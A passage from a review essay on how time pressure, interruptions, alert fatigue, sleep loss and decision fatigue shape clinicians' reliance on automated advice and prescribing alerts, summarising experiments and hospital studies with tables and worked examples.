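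The researchers conclude that time pressure may weaken this bias while increasing reliance on the AI in general. However, these may be the same change, because heavier reliance would make the bias look weaker even if experts treated agreeable and disagreeable advice alike. An expert who gives all advice a weight of 0.35 always ends up 65% as far from it as she started, and one who gives it a weight of 0.44 ends up 56% as far away.

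### Drones, luggage and letters

Experiments outside medicine have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people searched for targets in a simulated drone mission with an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended more on the aid, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

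Time pressure can improve performance with a good automated aid, because people with plenty of time often use the aid too little. Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, describe earlier work in which unhurried people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while hurried people tended to follow its advice and matched or beat it. In their own experiment, time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find, presumably because people needed the aid less.

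In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) found no such increase in dependence. They gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to find guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Participants uncovered each image piece by piece with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of it they searched. For half the images, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether the bag contained a weapon.

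Rieger and colleagues found that participants with five seconds were right 84% of the time, compared with 90% for those with ten. The aid had no detectable effect on this difference. The researchers point out that earlier experiments used much tighter limits, which may have left people little choice but to depend on the aid. Their own aid was also not very useful, since participants were right 88% of the time without it and 86% with it.

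With a better aid, the results were closer to those of Rice and colleagues. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support in a Visual Search Task*, Rieger and Manzey had people look for letters hidden in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made them do worse when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They searched less of the image under time pressure, and also when they had the aid, which suggests they followed it without checking thoroughly. But they never did as well as the aid alone, so they must still have overruled it too often or in the wrong cases.

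People who use automation more under time pressure do not necessarily think less. In a simulation of missile strike planning, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people used an automated planner more often when time was short, but found no significant change in how people approached the problem.

### Advice before and after a first answer

Whether time pressure makes people follow advice seems to depend on when the advice appears. In the second round of the pathology experiment, the AI's figure was on the screen while experts decided. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared this arrangement with one in which people had to answer before seeing the AI's advice.

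The 316 online participants, who were not recruited as clinicians, prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. Each alien had a best medicine and a second-best one. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%. Half the participants saw a countdown with a recommended limit of one minute per alien.

| When the AI's advice appeared | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Followed poor advice, no timer | Followed poor advice, timer |
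|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 66% | 51% | n/a | n/a |
| Before the person answered | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| After a first answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

The timer made people much more likely to follow poor advice when the advice came first. The increase was smaller when they had to answer before seeing the advice. Poor advice here means any recommendation other than the best medicine. Scores include half marks for the second-best medicine.

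Yet the advice also helped people more when they were short of time. Those who saw it first outscored those who had no AI by 23 points with the timer and by 11 points without it. Time pressure made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes, but it harmed their unaided decisions far more.

An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues shows a problem with testing the same people with and without a timer. The 159 participants alternated between timed and untimed blocks of five minutes, and once they had worked against the timer, they kept working quickly after it disappeared. The increase in following poor advice (from 51% to 56% when advice came first) was not significant. The pathology experts also switched between timed and untimed images, so some of them may have kept hurrying on the untimed ones, which would have hidden part of the timer's effect.

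Haste can also make people ignore advice. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) varied how long people had to study a problem and how long they had to make their final decision. People followed the AI more when they had longer for the final decision, and they generally stuck to their first answers. Someone who has already answered needs time to reconsider, so she is more likely to keep her answer when she has less time. The effect of having longer to study the problem depended on the task.

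Measuring only how often people follow an AI's advice can miss a decline in their ability to tell good advice from bad. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people with a time limit were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it would have corrected them, and also less likely to keep their own answer when the AI was wrong. Their accuracy fell slightly, but their overall rate of agreement with the AI might have changed little, because the first effect lowers agreement and the second raises it.

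### When haste should change a clinician's mind

Most of these results make sense if hurried people choose whatever finishes the task soonest, whether that means accepting the advice or keeping their own answer. A doctor in a busy clinic could therefore trust one piece of software too much and another too little.

Relying more on advice when time is short is often justified. In *The PERFORM Study*, junior doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology answered written questions without AI help. They got 73% right with unlimited time and 50% under a time limit, or 56% after adjustment for the timed questions being harder. Language models scored 77% on the untimed questions and 68% on the timed ones, so their lead over the doctors grew from about 4 points to 18. If doctors deferred to the models at the same rate in both conditions, whether the models were right or wrong, the advice would raise their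 scores nearly five times as much under the time limit.

This argument fails if the tool is no better than the hurried clinician. The luggage screeners who had five seconds were right 84% of the time, about as often as their aid, so they had little to gain by relying on it more. The argument also fails when a check takes only seconds, such as reading the last line of the record, which mentioned the pregnancy.

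Clinicians usually have a list of patients or samples to finish by the end of the day rather than a time limit for each case, so they can hurry through the easy ones and spend the time they save on a difficult one. A ten-second timer on every image prevents this, and may therefore exaggerate how much haste interferes with checking. But the timer may also have put less pressure on the pathologists than a real backlog would, since they could answer late without penalty and were almost exactly as confident with the timer as without it. A more realistic experiment would give clinicians a long list and a fixed finishing time, then record which recommendations they chose to check.

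## Interruptions and alerts

A clinician who has time to check a recommendation may still be interrupted partway through. The interruption can do more harm than the loss of time alone, because the clinician has to remember what is left to check.

### What happens to an interrupted check

Suppose the doctor treating the woman with Lyme disease is halfway through the woman's record when a nurse asks about another patient. To finish the check later, the doctor has to remember that she was checking, how far she had read and what she had found, while thinking about the nurse's question. When she turns back to the screen, she needs a few moments to work out where she was. She may reread some lines, or skip the rest because she thinks she has finished.

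Because the software has already filled in the doxycycline, the prescription looks complete even if the prescriber was interrupted before she finished reading the record. The medical students in the prescribing experiment had a better cue after an interruption, because their half-written orders showed what was missing.

On a real ward, clinicians don't always return to an interrupted task. Westbrook (2010), in *The impact of interruptions on clinical task completion*, timed emergency doctors at work and counted 6.6 interruptions an hour. The doctors spent less time on interrupted tasks and left some unfinished.

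Simulations show that interruptions can disrupt safety checks. *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue* (Westbrook, Raban and colleagues, 2018) cites a simulation in which every anaesthetist who responded at once to an interruption then failed to check a blood product before transfusing it. In *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* (Prakash, Koczmara and colleagues, 2014), nurses verified and gave chemotherapy in a simulated clinic, and significantly more of them made errors when interrupted. Of 18 interrupted nurses, 16 made a mistake in verifying the volume of drug in a syringe.

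### Nurses giving medicines and doctors prescribing

In the best-known field study, *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Woods and colleagues (2010) watched 98 nurses prepare and give 4,271 medicines on six hospital wards in Sydney, then compared what they saw with the patients' charts. Each interruption was associated with 12.7% more clinical errors, such as a wrong dose. Nurses made at least one clinical error with 25% of medicines when nobody interrupted them and with 39% when they were interrupted three times. The estimated risk of a major error rose from 2.3% with no interruptions to 4.7% with four. Experienced nurses made as many clinical errors as less experienced ones.

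The published counts suggest that a single interruption made little difference. Nurses made errors with 24.7% of the medicines that involved any interruption, no more than when they worked undisturbed. The error rate was higher in the 175 cases with three interruptions. Those cases may also have been more complicated, since a drug that takes longer to prepare leaves more time for interruptions and more chances for error.

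The later study of emergency physicians followed 36 doctors for 120 hours in a Sydney teaching hospital. Pharmacists who did not know when the interruptions had happened reviewed 239 of the doctors' medication orders. They found 27 clinical errors, such as a wrong drug, and 181 legal or procedural ones, such as an unapproved abbreviation. The doctors also took a working memory test and reported how they had slept.

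| Factor | Rate of clinical errors, as a multiple (95% interval) | Rate of legal or procedural errors, as a multiple (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption while prescribing | 2.8 (1.2–6.5) | 1.1 (0.8–1.5) |
| Doing another task while prescribing | 1.9 (0.8–4.7) | 1.9 (1.4–2.6) |
| Less sleep than usual | 16.4 (4.8–55.8) | 1.3 (0.8–2.3) |
| Ten more points on a 75-point memory test | 0.8 (0.7–0.9) | 0.8 (0.8–0.9) |

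Westbrook and colleagues suggest that interruptions affected only clinical errors because choosing a drug and dose takes more thought than writing an abbreviation. Checking also takes thought, so interruptions should affect it too. But the researchers estimated ten effects from only 27 clinical errors, and the wide intervals show that the estimates are imprecise, especially the one for sleep. Crowding in the department had no detectable effect on either kind of error.

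Neither study measured deference to a machine. The emergency doctors wrote on paper charts, so they had no software to defer to, and the nurses' errors were departures from a doctor's orders. The studies support the idea that interruptions disrupt careful work, but they don't show that an interrupted clinician accepts more bad advice.

Other research has found no harm from interruptions, even to careful work. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments that found none. In *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*, emergency physicians had to break off from a student's account of a patient to read an electrocardiogram. Switching tasks was not associated with how accurately they spotted heart attacks. A diagnosis may be easier to resume than a sequence of steps because the details of a patient's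 story are connected, whereas a nurse who loses her place in a list of checks has little to remind her. Clinicians also catch many of their own errors. In *Workflow interruption and nurses' mental workload in electronic health record tasks*, nurses corrected 68% of the errors they made while working in electronic records.

### Alerts as interruptions

Automated advice is a common source of interruptions. An *interruptive* alert requires a response before the clinician can go on, while a *passive* one appears on the screen without requiring a response. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a large hospital system whose inpatient staff received 53,106 interruptive alerts a month, which took about 71 hours in total. That is about five seconds per alert, but it leaves out the time clinicians need to get back to what they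 were doing and any steps they forget.

Alerts often appear when a clinician is focused on something else. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described opening a chart "with a very specific goal" and seeing an alert about updating the patient's resuscitation status. Closing such an alert quickly helps the clinician keep the original goal in mind, and may even prevent the alert from disrupting a check in progress.

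*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Reviewers judged 29% to 100% of these overrides appropriate, so a high override rate doesn't by itself mean that clinicians are ignoring good advice.

Recent figures are mostly lower, but they come from particular kinds of alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports that clinicians overrode 60% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in kidney disease. In almost two-thirds of those overrides, they explained that they would repeat the measurement or review the chart. Clinicians who did so were checking the advice, though the study counted their response as an override. A much smaller study, *Pharmacogenomic panel testing for personalized supportive oncology* (2026), reports 26 alerts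 about how patients' genes affect their response to drugs. Clinicians spent a median of seven seconds on each alert, accepted 31%, and dismissed 42% without changing the order.

A larger study of genetic alerts suggests why override rates vary so much. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about patients who break down certain painkillers slowly. Clinicians overrode 37% of them, with little change between 2020 and 2024. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% otherwise. Clinicians learn little from an alert about a drug that the patient seems to have tolerated. Emergency staff, who are often interrupted, overrode only 3 of 75 alerts, while rheumatologists overrode 57%. Perhaps more of the rheumatologists' patients were already taking these drugs.

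### Too many alerts, or the same ones again

Alert fatigue has two proposed causes. One is *overload*, in which clinicians receive more alerts than they have time to sort through, many of them useless. The other is *desensitization*, in which people respond less to an alert simply because they have seen it before. Hospitals should remove the useless alerts if overload is to blame, but might do better to change how alerts look if the cause is desensitization.

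Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the effects of workload and complexity from those of repetition. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. Because they accepted so few drug alerts, the evidence comes mainly from the reminders.

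Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient in the same year. Both results fit overload. To test for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a reminder about flu vaccination in older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

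If extra reminders really cause the 30% fall in acceptance, adding one may not lead a clinician to act on any more of them. Suppose she receives three reminders per visit and accepts 21% of them, which is close to the average in the study. With four, she would accept about 15%, so she would still act on only about 0.6 reminders per visit, as if she had time for a fixed number and ignored the rest.

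But ignoring reminders may be what causes clinicians to receive more of them, including more repeats, since a reminder about an overdue test will often come back until somebody orders the test. After clinicians had overridden a reminder once, they overrode its repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it the first time. Some of these repeated overrides must be sensible, since a patient who refused a vaccine in March may refuse it again in June.

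Ancker and colleagues found no effect of workload, but they measured it as the number of patients or visits per year, which depends largely on how many hours a clinician works. A part-time doctor who rushes through every clinic would have a low workload by this measure, so the result is weak evidence on whether hurried clinicians dismiss more alerts.

In one study, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. Pharmacists may have become more attentive, but the rate could also have fallen without any change in their behaviour. If pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always overrode, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%.

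There is also evidence that doctors become desensitized to alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, an 18-month study of a hospital, override rates rose most among doctors who received the most alerts.

In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues had 127 university students, most of whom can't have prescribed before, enter 60 prescriptions with alerts on 10%, 50% or 80% of them. All the students then entered 20 more prescriptions with the same ten alerts. The 10% group spent a median of 15.6 seconds on each alert, compared with 10.8 and 10.2 seconds for the other two groups. The faster groups responded correctly just as often, so they may only have become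 more efficient. It made no difference whether most of the earlier alerts had been relevant, perhaps because nobody told the students when they had responded wrongly.

### Dismissal as a habit

Dismissing an alert may become automatic with enough repetition. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied a single alert in a Singapore hospital that reminded doctors to consider removing a patient's urinary catheter. It returned every time a doctor opened the record until someone dealt with it. Doctors dismissed 91% of 66,049 alerts, mostly in under three seconds. The average time they took fell from 5.9 seconds the first time they saw the alert to 2.4 seconds by the sixtieth.

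Wang and colleagues modelled the strength of each doctor's habit with a rule that updates after every alert:

**Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + α(aₜ − Hₜ)**

Here *H* is the strength of the habit, from 0 to 1, and *a* is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 if she dealt with it. The learning rate, *α*, sets how much each response changes *H*. With a rate of 0.1, ten consecutive dismissals raise a new doctor's *H* from 0 to 0.65, and dealing with the next alert lowers it only to 0.59. At every level of seniority, doctors with a higher *H* were more likely to dismiss the next alert.

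This fits a self-reinforcing habit, but repeated dismissal can also be deliberate. A doctor who knows that her patient still needs the catheter can recognise the reminder within two seconds and doesn't have to read it again. Each patient set off about 35 alerts on average, and doctors dealt with about three of them, so the 91% figure doesn't mean that nine in ten patients went without a review.

### Alerts that block the screen

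Designers can make an alert harder to ignore by having it block the screen until the doctor responds. *Making electronic prescribing alerts more effective* (Scott, Shah and colleagues, 2011) compared blocking and non-blocking alerts in an experiment with 24 junior doctors. Each doctor completed 30 simulated prescribing tasks, with a blocking alert, a non-blocking alert or no alert chosen at random for each task.

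Blocking and non-blocking alerts both reduced errors, but blocking alerts reduced them far more. Without an alert, the odds of an error were 11.6 times as high as with a blocking alert and 3.2 times as high as with a non-blocking one. For example, if doctors made errors in half the tasks without an alert, they would make them in about 24% with non-blocking alerts and 8% with blocking ones. The experiment was too short to show whether the advantage would last after doctors had seen a few thousand alerts.

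Evidence from hospitals is less clear. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. These 58 included all four studies of purely passive alerts, none of which was a randomized trial. Across all types of alert, 8 of the 13 randomized trials found a benefit, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies. Most of the studies fell short on quality.

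Making an alert harder to override seems to change what doctors do. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied 123,914 prescriptions that broke a rule in a Shanghai hospital's software. Depending on the rule, the software let the doctor continue, required either a revision or a typed reason, or required a revision with no option to override.

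| What the software required | Share of prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% |
| A revision or a reason | 54.2% |
| A revision | 96.9% |

The hospital presumably kept its strictest setting for the clearest or most dangerous mistakes, so the contents of the alerts probably explain some of this difference. Tang and colleagues also counted every stopped prescription as a success, which assumes that the rules were right. In April 2024, pharmacists changed the rule on the dose of a nasal spray for children. The software had been flagging two to four of these prescriptions a month, but in May it flagged 3,022. Over the year, 85% of the flagged prescriptions for the spray never went through. If the new rule had been wrong, the same compliance would have spread the mistake to thousands of children.

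In an American trial, one group of doctors met a "nearly hard stop" if they tried to combine warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. Penn Medicine, the university health system that ran the trial, reports that these doctors gave the desired response to 57% of alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had faced delays in getting a drug they needed, though none came to harm. The trial counted a response as desired if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, so giving up on a drug the patient needed also counted as a success.

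### Why clinicians dismiss some advice and accept other advice

Overload can lead a clinician to ignore good advice and accept bad advice, even on a single prescription. Suppose the software fills in doxycycline for a pregnant patient, then shows a correct warning about pregnancy among several irrelevant ones. A hurried doctor closes all the warnings and signs the prescription. By leaving it unchanged, she has both accepted the software's bad recommendation and ignored its correct alert.

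The *default*, meaning what happens if the clinician does nothing more than she must, therefore affects which mistake she is likely to make.

| What the software does | Easiest response | Mistake if that response is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a warning that one click closes | Keep the order | Ignoring a correct warning |
| Suggests a change to a finished order | Keep the order | Missing a better treatment |
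| Fills in a prescription | Sign it | Giving an unsuitable drug |
| Blocks an order | Drop the order | Withholding a drug the patient needs |

Only the last two are commission errors. If a hospital makes its warnings harder to close, it may have fewer mistakes of the first kind and more of the last kind.

The easiest response to an alert isn't always the quickest overall. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians who postponed an alert about smoking saved no time, partly because the alert came back. But a clinician with a patient waiting may care more about saving time now than over the whole day.

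Past false alarms matter as well. A clinician who doesn't check a piece of advice can still guess whether to accept it. Accepting is the better guess when:

**qM − (1 − q)W > e**

Here *q* is the chance, judging by her experience of the advice, that it is right, *M* is the harm from rejecting right advice, and *W* is the harm from accepting wrong advice. The last term, *e*, is the extra effort of accepting, which is negative if accepting is easier.

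Suppose ignoring a correct drug warning does 600 minutes' worth of harm, and obeying a false one does 60 because the patient goes without a useful drug. If 1 warning in 20 is correct, accepting a warning without checking it has an expected value of 30 − 57 = −27 minutes, so the clinician should dismiss it. If 1 in 4 is correct, the expected value is 150 − 45 = 105 minutes, so the clinician should accept it. Counting a minute or two of effort would not change either answer.

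By this reasoning, a few extra clicks should rarely matter, yet blocking the screen made a large difference in the experiment with junior doctors. The doctors may sometimes have failed to notice the non-blocking alerts, or people may give too much weight to their own effort. In a hospital that reserves its strictest alerts for serious dangers, doctors may also reasonably take a blocked screen as a sign that the warning matters.

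People do not always guess as well as the formula allows. Ancker and colleagues mention *probability matching*, in which people respond to an alarm about as often as it turns out to be right. If 10 of 100 alerts are correct, a clinician who responds to 10 of the 100 without reading any will, on average, catch only one of the correct ones. Some people stop responding altogether. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) describes nursing staff who deliberately disabled or avoided alarms after too many false ones.

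The easiest response to automated advice is usually also the one that experience supports, so the effects of effort and experience are hard to separate in hospital records. Most drug alerts are easy to close and rarely useful, while a recommended prescription is easy to sign and usually right. The exceptions suggest that each has its own effect. Clinicians could override the genetic warnings about painkillers, but they accepted 96% of them when the patient had not had such a drug before. In the warfarin trial, doctors followed a warning about the same two drugs far more often when it was harder to override.

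The medical students in the earlier prescribing experiment erred towards obeying alerts, but students in another Australian experiment, by Baysari and colleagues, erred towards ignoring them. These students had to override irrelevant alerts and cancel the order when an alert was right. Their odds of responding correctly were 4.5 times as high when the right response was to override. They were right 88% of the time overall, which works out at roughly 95% for overriding and 81% for cancelling.

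The tasks differed in ways that could explain this. Baysari and colleagues' students had a list of medicines to enter as quickly as possible, so cancelling an order left the list incomplete. They could also judge each alert from facts already on the screen or their task sheet, such as an allergy. The medical students were in no hurry, but they had to look a drug up to rule out a false alert. When they didn't look it up, they must have guessed that obeying the alert was safer.

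## Fatigue, sleep loss and hours on shift

A doctor who has been up all night, a nurse who has watched a steady monitor for three hours and a general practitioner seeing her thirtieth patient of the day are tired for different reasons. Their tiredness may also have different effects on how they treat automated advice.

### Three kinds of fatigue

Sleep loss slows people's reactions and makes brief lapses of attention more likely, especially in the early morning, when the body clock is at its lowest point. A doctor short of sleep might check automated advice less because checking has become harder, or more because she knows she is likely to make mistakes.

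*Vigilance decrement* is the decline in attention during long, monotonous work in which important events are rare. It can affect people who have slept well. It should mainly cause omission errors, since a nurse watching a monitor has to notice any change the system fails to flag. A recommendation that needs a response interrupts the monotony, so it is less clear that this kind of fatigue would make her accept bad advice.

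*Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) defines decision fatigue as a gradual shift towards decisions that take less thought. This shift doesn't necessarily lead to more mistakes. Late in a clinic, it would be expected to make a doctor more likely to sign a prescription that the software has filled in, but also to close a warning unread or leave an optional tool unopened. Decision fatigue therefore predicts more deference to some advice and more disuse of other advice.

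A clinician ten hours into a shift may have all three kinds of fatigue. She may also have a longer queue, sicker patients and fewer colleagues to ask than in the first hour. A study that records only the time of day or the hours on shift cannot separate these causes.

### A night without sleep

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, directly tested whether sleep loss makes people defer to an automated aid. They used the simulated life-support system from the checking experiments described earlier. The 32 participants were engineering students, who trained for four hours and then had to pass a skills test.

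Each student did one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first. In each session, students diagnosed faults alone for 40 minutes, with an automated aid for two hours, and then alone again for 40 minutes. The researchers told them that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses.

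The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until the end of the two aided hours in the second session, when it got one wrong. By then, 16 of the students were working at night and 16 by day.

| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Share of the necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

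Sleepy students checked more thoroughly and made fewer commission errors. Slowness could explain some of the extra three seconds, but the students were only 16 milliseconds slower at night on a plain reaction-time test. Slowness also wouldn't explain why they opened more of the readings.

The difference in commission errors depends on a few students. If one more student had followed the wrong diagnosis at night, the difference would no longer be significant in an exact test on the counts. The figures for time and readings are more stable because they come from all 32 students across many faults, but the differences are smaller.

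Among the daytime students, the seven who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 61.5% of the readings needed to check it, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them. But in the earlier experiment with this simulation, most of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every necessary reading and still missed the contradiction.

The students' care at night had a cost. They were slower at the side task of clicking on an icon, and slowed further as the session went on. They also rated the work as more effortful. (They kept up another side task, recording carbon dioxide levels, about as well as by day.)

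The researchers also compared a version of the aid that only diagnosed the fault with one that also carried out the repair once the student confirmed it. Students with the second version dealt with faults as quickly at night as by day, but had more trouble at night once the aid was no longer available. A tired clinician who performs well with software may also struggle if the system goes down at night.

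### Why sleepy people might check more

Reichenbach and colleagues had thought either result was possible. In earlier research on similar tasks, people who had missed a night's sleep gathered less information. Relying on the aid would have been an easy way to save effort.

Reichenbach and colleagues draw on a theory called *compensatory control* to explain their findings. Under this theory, tired people put in extra effort to protect the task they consider most important and let less important ones slip. In the simulation, diagnosing faults correctly was the main task, and clicking on the icon was secondary. The researchers also cite evidence that people who have missed a night's sleep take fewer risks. Finally, they suggest that students opened more readings to keep themselves awake, which would make sense mainly when the workload is light.

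This account fits the results, but its prediction for a hospital depends on what the clinician sees as her main task. A doctor admitting patients overnight may see examining the next patient as her main task and checking a dose filled in by the software as a minor one. The account then predicts that she will keep up her effort on the examination and skip the check.

It was also unusually easy for the students to be careful. A check took a few clicks, they had just practised it, and there was no queue. They lost only one night's sleep, and knew that researchers were watching for its effects. A doctor who has slept badly for months may no longer notice that she is impaired, and so have less reason to compensate. In the study of emergency doctors' prescribing described earlier, less sleep than usual was associated with far more clinical errors, although those doctors had no software to check.

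The experiment is therefore good evidence that sleep loss does not necessarily make people defer to automated advice, but much weaker evidence that sleep-deprived clinicians check it well.

### Early mornings and dull tasks

Extra checking doesn't always catch an automated aid's mistake. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues gave 49 people the same life-support simulation at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., without keeping anyone up all night. Before the aid made its first mistake, the 5 a.m. group looked at the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the 5 p.m. group. The 5 a.m. group also took more steps to confirm a wrong diagnosis from the aid than a correct one, while the 5 p.m. group did not.

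Yet the early group's diagnoses were no more accurate. When the aid was wrong, only 17% of repair orders across both groups were right, compared with 66% for a later fault that participants diagnosed without any aid. Participants had at most an hour's training on the simulation, so many of them may have looked at the right readings without knowing enough to see that the readings contradicted the aid. With so few correct repairs, the experiment was also unlikely to show an advantage for either group.

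Tiredness impaired performance on a duller task. Clegg and colleagues had 47 people steer a moving target, manage fuel and respond to radio messages while watching for several signals, including a red light. People caught 85% of the red lights at 5 p.m. but only 64% at 5 a.m. The drop appeared only when the steering was hardest, and the researchers found no significant drop on the other three tasks.

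Clegg and colleagues think that complex, interesting work rouses people enough to counteract tiredness, while watching for a light does not. Their earlier review of research on sleep disruption found that performance fell more on simple monitoring and reaction tasks than on complex ones, which fits this explanation. However, each of their own trials lasted only ten minutes, so the red-light result concerns the time of day, not how attention declines over a long spell.

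If the same holds in medicine, a tired clinician may still examine a recommendation closely but fail to notice a problem the software has not flagged. Fatigue would then cause more omission errors but not more commission errors. The life-support experiments could not test this, because an alarm sounded for every fault, including those the aid misdiagnosed.

### Prescribing by time of day

The usual evidence for decision fatigue in medicine is that doctors' decisions change over the day. Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, list many examples. Primary care doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on, and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. They were less likely to prescribe suitable statins, which lower cholesterol, to patients with later appointments. Rates of cancer screening and flu vaccination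 also fell over the day.

In *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out-of-Hours Primary Care* (2025), ten doctors and nurse practitioners described noticing the effects of decision fatigue over a shift and using deliberate strategies to keep their decisions steady. But clinicians who feel worn out may still make much the same decisions as they did earlier in the shift.

Gutman and colleagues looked for the pattern in about 2 million visits to Israeli military clinics between 2015 and 2019.

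| Decision | 8 a.m. | Noon | 1 p.m. | 4 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics for a cold or similar infection | 9.7% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| Spinal X-ray for back pain | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Sick leave | 12.4% | 10.9% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Referral to an emergency department | 2.3% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 3.0% |

The researchers had chosen antibiotics and X-rays because earlier work suggested that both were sensitive to decision fatigue, but neither showed a consistent trend. Sick leave fell steadily, and emergency referrals rose, dipped after lunch and rose again. Gutman and colleagues interpret the sick leave and referral patterns as decision fatigue, arguing that tired doctors choose options that save effort and suit the organisation.

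It is hard to see what result would have counted against this interpretation, because a rise in sick leave over the day could also have been attributed to fatigue. Refusing leave to a soldier who wants it may well take more effort than granting it. The trend may also reflect when the sickest soldiers visit the clinic. Those who wake up feeling ill probably go first thing, when they are most likely to need the day off, and the study did not adjust for how ill patients were.

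### The trouble with ego depletion

Gutman and colleagues base decision fatigue on *ego depletion*, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it leaves less for the next task. In a typical experiment, some people first do a task that takes self-control, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, while others do an easier one. Everyone then does a second task that takes self-control. If the theory is right, the first group should do worse.

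In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall that their earlier analysis of published studies found an average depletion effect of 0.62 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. But small studies with striking results are more likely to be published, and another team that corrected for this found an effect close to zero.

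Two large replications then found little or no ego-depletion effect. The first involved 23 laboratories and 2,141 people. In a commentary on it, *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Dang (2016) objects that its first task may not have been depleting. In the original version, people formed a habit of crossing out every letter "e" and then had to resist it under new rules, but the replication left out the habit-forming stage.

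Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) tested ego depletion again in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. The effect was 0.06 standard deviations, which was not significant. With an effect that size, a depleted person would do worse than a non-depleted person about 52% of the time. In other analyses, they found a slightly larger effect, which seemed stronger in people who reported more fatigue. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the project does not settle whether ego depletion exists.

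These experiments test the effects of a short exercise, so they can't rule out changes after eight hours of difficult decisions, but they do remove the main theoretical reason for expecting such changes. A better reason might be that effort feels more burdensome when people are tired, so they think less about each decision even though they are still able to think it through.

### Telephone nurses in Sweden

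Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, based their study on this idea that effort becomes harder with fatigue. Their data covered 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. On each call, the nurse used a five-point scale to rate how urgently the patient needed to be seen. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would more often give their usual rating for that kind of complaint, and would choose higher ratings to be safe. They fixed their predictions and analyses before they had access to the data.

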